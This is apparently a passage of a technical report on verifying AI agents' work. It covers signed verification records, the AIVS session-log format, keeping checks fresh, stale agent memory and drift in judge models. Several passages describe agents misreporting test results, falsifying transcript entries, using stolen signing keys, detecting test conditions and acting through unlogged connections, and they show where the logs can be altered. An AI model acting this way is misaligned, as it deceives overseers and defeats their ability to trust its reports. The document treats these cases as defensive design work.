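The record also names the issuer and gives the times of issue and expiry. It may include the claim's text, but the digest alone is enough for a company to prove later which claim the checker tested, without publishing private details. A digest does not hide a short or predictable claim well, because anyone can compute the digests of likely wordings and compare them with it.

A web address alone is weak evidence, since the page may change or disappear. Krausz calls a source "pinned" when the record includes a digest of the content the checker received. Anyone with a copy of that content can then confirm that it is what the checker used. This only works if someone kept a copy, because nobody can rebuild a file from its digest.

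A checker could pin only the sources that suit its verdict, so Krausz requires it to pin every source whose content it received. He argues that requiring it to pin every source that contradicts the outcome wouldn't work, because the checker decides what counts as a contradiction. What the checker received is a matter of fact, so if it leaves out received content, it has signed a false statement. But nobody can detect the omission from the record, and only the checker vouches for the retrieval time.

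A relying party can recompute the recorded decision instead of trusting it. It checks the signature, fetches the decision rule, confirms the rule's digest, and applies the rule to the outcome, confidence and probing result. If it gets "halt" where the record has "act", it rejects the record.

The rule's digest is necessary because the confidence threshold is in the rule, not in the record. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the checker issues a record with a confidence of 0.85, so the decision is "halt". If the rule's publisher later lowers the threshold to 0.8 under the same name, an auditor who repeats the calculation will get "act" and conclude that the original decision was a mistake. The digest shows that the rule has changed. Krausz requires publishers to issue any new rule under a new name, so that auditors can still check old records against the old rule. The drawback is that nobody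 can amend a published rule. The reference rule in his own proposal predates the "instrument failure" label, so adding the label will require a new rule.

Krausz writes that "the verifier never trusts the issuer's runtime", meaning that a relying party need not trust the checker's software to have applied the rule correctly. But the recalculation starts from the outcome and confidence that the checker signed, and doesn't derive "verified" or 0.91 from the evidence again. Krausz suggests that relying parties sample records and compare them with the checker's published benchmark results. This could expose systematically inflated confidence but would rarely settle whether a particular verdict is right.

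### Why missing information halts the action

Under Krausz's rules, an agent must halt if the record is missing, malformed or expired, if its signature fails, or if nobody can find the rule it names. If a missing record allowed the action, an agent could get past an unfavorable check by withholding the result. Similarly, a claim that nobody has adversarially probed leads to "halt" even at high confidence, since otherwise skipping the probe would be the easiest way to pass it.

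Halting also stops correct work. A relying party that can't obtain the checker's public key must halt, even though it has learned nothing about the refund fix. Krausz therefore requires it to report an unknown key separately from a failed signature, because with an unknown key the signature was never checked. A shop that sees only "halt" might suspect forgery when it just needs an updated list of keys.

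The rule is less strict about evidence. A record can still lead to "act" if it has no evidence list, if the checker didn't pin its sources, or if the relying party's copy of a source doesn't match the digest. Krausz allows a missing list so that older records, which don't have one, remain valid. He allows a mismatch because the relying party knows only that the content differs, not why.

A malformed evidence list halts the action but a missing one doesn't, so a careless checker is better off leaving the list out. Anyone who needs the evidence, perhaps to release code that pays out money, has to add their own rule to reject records without it.

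### A valid signature on a wrong verdict

Krausz's reference implementation scored 57.6% on AVeriTeC, a benchmark of claims that fact-checkers had already checked (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). Krausz doesn't say which measure the score uses. If it is the share of claims judged correctly, the implementation misjudged about 42 claims in every 100. Those wrong verdicts could all still have valid signatures, digests and log receipts.

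Not all of those errors would lead to an action, and the checker may be right more often about the claims that pass the decision rule. Krausz doesn't publish the error rate for records that end in "act", which is the figure a relying party most needs. The score, dated 28 May 2026, is also for an earlier version of the checking system, so the current version may do better or worse.

### Existing formats and their standing

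Software developers already have formats for signed statements about how a program was made. With in-toto, they can record the steps in making software and who carried them out. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers how a build service produced a program and how well it protected the build. For the refund fix, such statements could link the program on the shop's server to commit 4e1c9a7, but they wouldn't show that the program refunds the right amount.

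Birkholz and colleagues list both among the formats that a statement in a SCITT log may use. SCITT is designed to work regardless of what a statement contains. The log operator may be unable to read a statement, because the issuer can encrypt it or submit only its digest.

| Work | Role for an agent's check | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto, SLSA | Describe how the software was made and built | Existing formats, which the SCITT architecture lists |
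| SCITT (RFC 9943) | Registers signed statements in an append-only log | IETF Proposed Standard, June 2026 |
| COSE Receipts (RFC 9942) | Prove that an entry is in a log, and that the log has only grown | IETF Proposed Standard, June 2026 |
| AIVS | Packages the log of an agent's session | Individual draft, September 2026, expires March 2027 |
| Krausz's draft | Records a check and decides whether the agent may act | Individual draft, October 2026, expires April 2027 |

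A Proposed Standard has gone through public review and, unlike an individual draft, represents IETF consensus. SCITT also generalizes an idea already used in practice by Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

There is much less evidence of use with agents. Krausz refers to services that already issue his records in production, but doesn't say how many there are or what happened when agents relied on them. The published tests concern the format. Working only from the draft's text, one developer wrote a program to check evidence lists and reported that it agreed with 40 of 44 published test cases. The other four treat records that lack a required field as acceptable, which Krausz says is a mistake in the test cases. Nobody has reported a run on the corrected test cases. Even complete agreement would show only that two people read the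 format the same way, not that the records help anyone catch a false claim.

Stone names one reference implementation of AIVS, a program called Conduit, from which the format developed, and likewise gives no figures on use.

Many organizations would also have trouble telling which agent a record belongs to. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% have agents use shared keys to access other software. If five agents share one signing key, a signature can show only that someone with access to that key signed the statement. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and found no single standard that covers an agent's identity from enrollment to retirement.

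### What an AIVS record leaves unprotected

Of the proposals, AIVS deals most directly with agents' sessions. Its log has one row for each action, with the tool, inputs, output, cost and time. An archive holds the log, a small program that lets the recipient check the chain offline, and usually a signature. Stone's goals include making any change to a logged action detectable.

Each row's digest covers only the row number, session, type of action, tool, cost, time and previous digest, not the inputs, the output or any error message. If someone later changes the output of the agent's refund tests from "211 passed, 1 failed" to "212 passed", the chain remains valid. In Stone's example, the checking program prints "This session proof is intact and unmodified." at the end of a successful run.

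Stone made this choice so that developers can shorten long outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain. It seems better to get the same benefit by removing passwords first, then recording a digest of the complete output in each row before anyone shortens it. Only the original output would then match the digest.

The signature in AIVS is optional, and without it anyone can edit a row and recompute the chain. Even a signed log can be forged, because the archive also supplies the public key. A forger can sign a false log with a new key and enclose that key, so the recipient needs to get the agent's public key from outside the archive.

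The draft's checking procedure also never recomputes the digest of the whole chain from the rows. It checks the rows and, separately, the signature on the stored digest, so a program that followed the procedure literally would accept a new log with an old signature. An actual implementation may well include the missing step. Recipients who run the enclosed program also have to trust the party whose record they are checking, since a dishonest producer could enclose a program that approves everything. Stone offers a separate copy of the program for organizations that prohibit enclosed programs, and it would be sensible for everyone to use it.

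### False logs, stolen keys and uninformed signers

Even if those gaps were repaired, it would still matter who wrote the log. Stone acknowledges that an agent that controls its own logging can invent actions from the start and produce a consistent chain. The hash chain then only protects the invented history from later changes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found falsified entries in some agents' transcripts.

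A stolen key lets an attacker create records that look exactly like genuine ones. If an agent obtained the test service's private key, it could sign "212 passed" for any version. A public log helps a little, because the test service can monitor it for reports it never made. If the log operator is honest, the log's timestamps also help distinguish records made before the theft from later ones, which are doubtful.

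The standards leave much of the response to a stolen key to others. Birkholz and colleagues say that issuers must clearly announce a compromise, but they do not specify how to revoke keys, and Steele and colleagues do not specify how to withdraw receipts. Anyone who checks an old receipt offline may therefore never learn that the key was stolen. If the stolen key belongs to the log operator, the operator can roll the log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. Honest reports registered after that point must then be registered again.

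A signer can also be honest and have a secure key, yet know nothing about the claim. Suppose the agent sends "212 tests passed" to a company service that signs whatever it receives and forwards the statement to a public log. The engineer can confirm the signature, the digest and the log receipt, even though only the agent has seen the tests. The signature is good evidence that the agent made the claim at about that time, which may matter in a dispute, but it is not evidence that the tests passed.

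Digital identities for running programs have the same limit. Otsuka and colleagues note that such a credential can prove a trusted process is at the other end of a connection, but does not guarantee what that process will do. A record should therefore specify what the signer observed. The same signer could sign either "the test service ran the suite" or "the test service received this result from the agent", but only the first statement reports a check.

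### Records made outside the agent's reach

When a lot depends on the record, Stone recommends taking the logging away from the agent and giving it to a separate trusted process, a hardware security module or an outside logging service. A hardware security module keeps a private key from being copied, but it will still sign a false result if the agent can send it one. A test service that fetches the code itself, runs the tests and signs the results offers much better protection, because the agent never handles the results.

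The earlier example with 1,000 outputs shows how much this could help. The tests pass 665 of the 700 correct outputs and 120 of the 300 wrong ones. Suppose the agent falsely reports a pass in one-fifth of the cases where the tests fail.

| What the relying party accepts | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | P(correct given accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report of a pass | 672 | 156 | 0.81 |
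| A pass signed by the test service | 665 | 120 | 0.85 |

The signed results remove the 36 wrong outputs that were accepted because of a false report. The other 120 passed the tests, so they are still accepted, and each now has an authentic record of a successful check. Catching them would require better tests.

The agent can also influence the results of a service that it cannot alter. It may have written some of the 212 tests, or written code that detects when it is running under test. An outside log also doesn't cover work that never reaches it. If the service records every request through one network connection, an agent with a second connection can act without leaving an entry. A tool can also return a misleading response, as Jeffries found with the archive search, and an outside log will preserve that response exactly.

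Even when the agent can't alter the log, the company that runs the agent usually can, and it may also want a favorable result. The company could run the test service repeatedly and register only the passes, or keep a second service whose results it never publishes. An outside log operator can prevent the company from rewriting registered results, but an auditor would need access to the test service itself to find the runs the company didn't register.

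## When does a check go out of date?

The signature on the test service's report of 6 October will still match its text next year. By then, the refund code, the shop's rules and the tests may all be different. Freshness concerns whether a check still applies to the present output, evidence and conditions. Four things can change after a check:

| What changes | In the refund example | How to notice |
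|---|---|---|
| The output | The agent edits the refund function after the test run | The code's digest no longer matches the one in the report |
| The evidence | The shop raises its 5-dollar fee to 6 dollars | Fetch the refund policy again and compare digests |
| The checker | A provider replaces the reviewing model with a new version | Have the model review stored cases with known answers again |
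| The conditions of use | The payment service starts to refuse refunds on orders older than 60 days | Test against the live service, or watch for refused refunds |

A change in the conditions of use is the hardest to notice, because the code, the policy and the tests all keep the same digests. A model gap, as Krentsel and colleagues call it, can therefore appear long after a sound check. If the record lists the assumptions behind the check, such as the payment service's version, somebody can monitor them for changes.

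### Two changes that pass separately

Suppose two agents start from commit 4e1c9a7. The first changes the refund function to work in cents, to avoid rounding errors, and updates all the existing tests and every part of the program that calls it. The second adds a function for goods that arrive broken.

```
# First agent: price in cents
def refund(price):
    if price >= 5000:
        return price
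    return price - 500

# Second agent: both amounts in dollars
def refund_broken(price, delivery):
    return refund(price) + delivery
```

The second agent also adds a test in which a broken 60-dollar item with a 4-dollar delivery charge should give 64. Each agent's version passes all its tests, because `refund` still works in dollars in the second agent's copy. The agents edited different files, so Git combines the changes without reporting a conflict. In the combined version, `refund` treats 60 as 60 cents, subtracts 500 and returns −440. The new function then returns −436, so its test fails.

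Binding each report to a digest keeps anyone from mistaking the two separate passes for a pass of the combined version. The combined version has its own digest, which appears in neither report, so its status is "not evaluated". A release system that requires a report for the exact digest will hold the release until the test service has tested the combined version. Ten changes would have 45 possible pairs, but the shop only needs to test the one combination it will release. If another change is added before the release, the digest changes and the tests must run again.

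The digest has to cover everything that affects the result, including libraries and settings, because the same commit can behave differently with a newer payment library. Even correcting a spelling mistake in a comment changes the digest and triggers an unnecessary test run. This is usually acceptable because it is hard to decide automatically which edits are harmless. Retesting finds only the conflicts that some test covers, so the combined version would have passed without the second agent's test.

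### Between the check and the action

Security engineers distinguish the time of check from the time of use. If the test service passes the code at 14:12 and the engineer releases "the latest version" at 16:00, an edit made at 15:00 is released unchecked. Releasing the tested code by its digest prevents this.

A digest can't prevent changes in the outside world, though. Suppose an agent confirms at 14:12:00 that nobody has refunded an order, and pays the refund at 14:12:05. If another agent pays it at 14:12:03, the customer gets the money twice, even though the first agent's check was correct. To prevent this, the software has to make the check and the payment a single step that no other payment can interrupt. For example, the database can reserve the order for one agent and refuse the other.

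The gap between a check and the action that relies on it can't always be eliminated. The IETF's *RFC 9334*, which defines the terms "attester", "verifier" and "relying party", notes that a system's state can always change immediately after it produces evidence. The realistic aim is a gap short enough for the relying party to accept. The relying party should also measure a result's age when it acts, not only when it first accepts the result. Otherwise, a check accepted in the morning could still authorize payments in the evening.

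### Three clocks in one record

Krausz gives a verification record three clocks, because its parts go out of date at different speeds.

| Clock | What sets it | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The record's expiry time | The relying party must halt |
| Calibration | The date until which the measurement of the checker's accuracy is valid | Somebody should check the claim again, but the relying party may still act if its own policy allows |
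| Evidence | When the checker retrieved its oldest source | Somebody should check the claim again, and the relying party may use the record only to review past actions |

The remedies also differ: a new signature, a new measurement of the checker against its benchmark, or a new retrieval of the sources. With a single expiry date, all three would have to be repeated as often as the one that goes out of date soonest.

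Evidence age is counted from retrieval because signing a new record doesn't make old evidence newer. Suppose the checker fetched the shop's refund policy on 1 August and signed its record on 6 October. It would have missed any change to the policy in between. It could also sign a new record every week without looking at the policy again. Krausz dropped an earlier convention that let the issuer declare how long its evidence would remain valid. Such a date is only the issuer's prediction, while the retrieval time is a fact about the past. The oldest source sets the age of the whole set, so a set containing an October test log and the August policy is dated from August.

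The retrieval time doesn't show when someone wrote the content, and a server may return an old copy. Because the evidence list is optional, some records have no evidence timestamp. The timestamps can also be inconsistent. In the draft's sample record, the signature is dated 31 May 2025 and expires a day later, but the evidence is dated 1 September 2026. The sample only illustrates the format, but a relying party would do well to check that the evidence is older than the signature.

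### Proving that an answer is recent

A timestamp is only as good as the clock behind it. The IETF document describes three ways to establish when somebody produced evidence or a result:

- Synchronized clocks: the sender signs the time along with its claims, and the receiver compares it with its own clock. Both clocks must be trustworthy, and many secure hardware environments have no clock of their own.
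- Nonces: the receiver sends an unpredictable value, called a nonce, and the sender signs it together with its answer. The signature must then be newer than the nonce. This takes an extra message, and the receiver has to remember each nonce.
- Epoch identifiers: a distributor regularly sends everyone a new identifier, and senders include the latest one in their answers. Receivers accept the current identifier and perhaps a few recent ones. They don't need to remember a value for each request, but an attacker who delays the identifiers can make old evidence look current.

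Suppose the engineer's checking program wants to know which code the payment server is running, and the server's clock is two hours fast. With a nonce, the exchange could go as follows:

1. At 10:00:00 by its own clock, the program sends the server a nonce.
2. The server computed the digest of its running code at 11:20:00 by its own clock. At 12:00:10 it signs the nonce, the digest and the time between the two events, which is 40 minutes and 10 seconds.
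3. At 10:00:20 by its own clock, the program checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.

The program then adds two intervals:

$$(10{:}00{:}20 - 10{:}00{:}00) + (12{:}00{:}10 - 11{:}20{:}00) = 40\text{ min }30\text{ s}$$

Each subtraction uses only one clock, so the two-hour error cancels out, and the digest is at most as old as the result. If the engineer allows 15 minutes, the program rejects the answer, although the server signed it only seconds earlier. The nonce shows when the server signed, but the program has to trust the server about the 40 minutes.

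An engineer could use a nonce in the same way to stop an agent from presenting last week's test report as new. The test service would have to rerun the tests after receiving the nonce, because attaching a new nonce to a stored result doesn't show whether the current code passes.

Engineers are still working out detailed formats for these methods. *Nonce-based Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Signing Requests (CSRs)* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) applies nonces to requests for digital certificates, and *Epoch Markers* (2026) defines a format for epoch identifiers.

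### How quickly do facts change?

Even evidence of known age may or may not still hold. If the fact behind a claim has a constant chance $q$ of changing each day, the probability that it is unchanged after $n$ days is

$$P(\text{unchanged}) = (1-q)^n$$

If a check has a 2% chance of going out of date each day, the probability that it is still current after 30 days is $0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$. The table compares this with a lower and a higher daily chance.

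| Daily chance of change | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days | Days it stays at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 105 |
| 2% | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.04 | below 0.01 | 1 |

The checker may also have been wrong. In the earlier example, an output that passed the middle checker was correct with probability 0.85. If the facts behind it change independently at 2% a day, the probability that the output was correct and those facts are unchanged after 30 days is about $0.85 \times 0.55 \approx 0.46$.

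A constant rate is a bad assumption when changes follow a schedule. If the shop revises its fees every 1 January, a check from November is reliable only until the end of December. Changes also come in bursts, as when agents edit a program all week and then leave it alone for months. A single event, such as the theft of a signing key, can invalidate hundreds of checks at once.

An average rate of change misleads when it combines stable and unstable facts. Suppose half of the facts never change and the other half each have a 4% daily chance of changing. The average starts at 2% a day. If it stayed there, 55% of the facts would be unchanged after 30 days and 16% after 90. Instead, 65% are unchanged after 30 days and 51% after 90, because the average falls as the unstable facts change and mostly stable ones remain.

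A fixed expiry date can therefore be too late or too early. Thirty days is far too long if the shop changes its policy tomorrow, and needlessly short for a sound proof about one exact version of the code. It's better to use the date as an outer limit and withdraw the status earlier if anything the check relied on changes, which requires a record of those things.

### Agents that rely on old checks

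Agents with long-term memory often lack such a record. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated long histories in which agents check software packages and other objects before publishing them and remember the results. In one history, a library called grouse v2 passes its check. The library uses a model that depends on a signing key, onyx v4. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks for the library. The agent finds the stored pass, which was correct when recorded, and publishes the library without checking it again.

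Agents whose memory stored separate facts published 62% of the objects that had failed because of a dependency (844 of 1,364), but only 1.2% of those that had failed directly. For dependency failures, the rate rose from 55% for objects one step from the failure to 71% for those three or more steps away. Wang and colleagues had told the agents to reuse what memory already established, which explains part of the high rate. In a smaller test, removing that instruction lowered the rate from 66.5% to 40.5%.

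A remedy called Tether stores the exact versions that each verdict depends on. If any of these versions has failed or is no longer the latest, the memory shows the verdict as unsettled and the agent checks again. With Tether, agents published only 4 of the 1,364 objects and ran 37% fewer checks than agents that checked everything. Discarding every stored verdict after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

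Tether works only if the memory captures the dependencies and the failures. When users stated the dependencies in a separate session, agents published 9.4% to 22.1% of the affected objects. In a test with 24 real security advisories, when users mentioned an advisory only in passing, agents published about two-thirds of the directly affected versions, with or without Tether. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent should check everything if dependencies may be missing and even one bad publication is unacceptable.

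Agents may also fail to follow a link to newer evidence. In the main scenario of *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), agents inherited six short memories and could look up the sources of two. One memory banned a discount that had lost customers, but a newer record had lifted the ban. Agents looked up that memory's source in about one episode in five. In three runs, including one with a different scenario, they followed the outdated memory in 74.7% to 77.3% of episodes.

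When Nakayashiki spent one of the two lookups on the outdated memory, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. This required knowing which memory was outdated, so it measures how much harm was avoidable and is not a usable method. Showing the date of the newest source record beside each memory barely changed what the agents looked up. Telling them to prefer memories that state a limit on a possible action worked much better, but in that test the outdated memory stated such a limit.

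Ordinary memory search doesn't filter out old entries because, as *PACMI* (2026) points out, an outdated memory can remain highly relevant to the question. Models also often accept an outdated assumption when the user's question contains it, as *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found on a benchmark of 400 scenarios.

Reviewing models can be misled by an incomplete record of changes. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested four models as judges of answers that cited technical standards. The models received the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards. In some tests they also received a line from a register that listed an old standard as in force because its replacement was missing. The table covers 24 answers that cited such a standard.

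| Judge | Errors caught from the texts alone | Errors caught with the incomplete register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. With a warning that the register was incomplete, the first three models again caught most of the cases they had begun to miss, but the warning also brought back false alarms about standards still in force. The test covers only one collection of documents, but anyone who gives a reviewer a list of known changes should add that the list may have gaps.

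### When the checker changes

A false acceptance rate measured on one version of a reviewing model may not apply to the next. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how successive versions of three open-weight models scored the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% differed from the previous version's. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read only the comments could easily miss the problem. The same model's scores on code reviews still separated good work from bad.

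If a new version of the judge moves every score by a similar amount, users can recalibrate. If it changes the ranking, they need to score the old work again. If it gives nearly all the work the same score, they shouldn't use it for that task. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls on known cases to tell these situations apart before the new version judges anything important.

A change in the checker can be mistaken for a change in the work. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade school essays and compared five pairs of model versions. All five version changes shifted the scores, one by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that made that switch could have seen its scores fall by that much even though its students wrote as well as before. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

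Providers can also change a hosted model without changing its name. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses programs use to reach a model, for more than four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of possible first tokens in the reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers looked for larger shifts. They found 9 likely changes at the provider Fireworks, or 2.2 per endpoint per year, and 11 at Chutes, or 0.8 per endpoint per year.

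Some of these changes may come from new hardware or software around the same model, and the method doesn't show whether the answers got worse. It also works only where the provider returns probabilities, as 23% of reachable endpoints on the OpenRouter gateway did. The study covers hosted models in general, not only judges. Still, the model name in a verification record shows which model the checker requested, not necessarily what ran. *ROSE* (2026) labels each judge with its model and release month and keeps old scores under the old label. These labels track announced changes but can't reveal unannounced ones.

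Stored cases with human labels can reveal a change in a reviewing model, as *Who Drifted* (2026) explains. Suppose the reviewer approved 80% of an agent's fixes in September and 65% in October. Either the agent's work has got worse or the reviewer has become stricter. To find out which, the company can have the reviewer judge again 50 old fixes whose quality its engineers have already established. Those fixes haven't changed, so if the verdicts shift by more than their normal variation, the reviewer must have changed. If the verdicts stay the same, the drop in approvals more likely comes from the new fixes.

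The stored cases should resemble the current work. Zhang and Yang compared two Gemma versions and found the newer one stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on a small test set that included deliberately clean and flawed examples. On the wider set of proposals, the difference was only 0.11 and could have been zero. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends repeating such validation regularly, since providers may update or retire models without notice.

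### Corrected yardsticks

A score can become outdated even if the model and its answers stay the same, because the benchmark may turn out to be wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In March 2026, METR fixed an error in its time horizons. A model's time horizon is an estimate of how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so a reported horizon of 10 hours could become 8 hours.

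The SWE-bench audits likewise found flaws that had been there from the start. An expiry date on the old scores would not have helped much, since nobody could predict when someone would find the errors. A record needs the benchmark's version as well as the model's, and anyone relying on the score has to look for later corrections. Otherwise, someone comparing an old FrontierMath score with a new one may credit the model with an improvement that came from the corrected problems.
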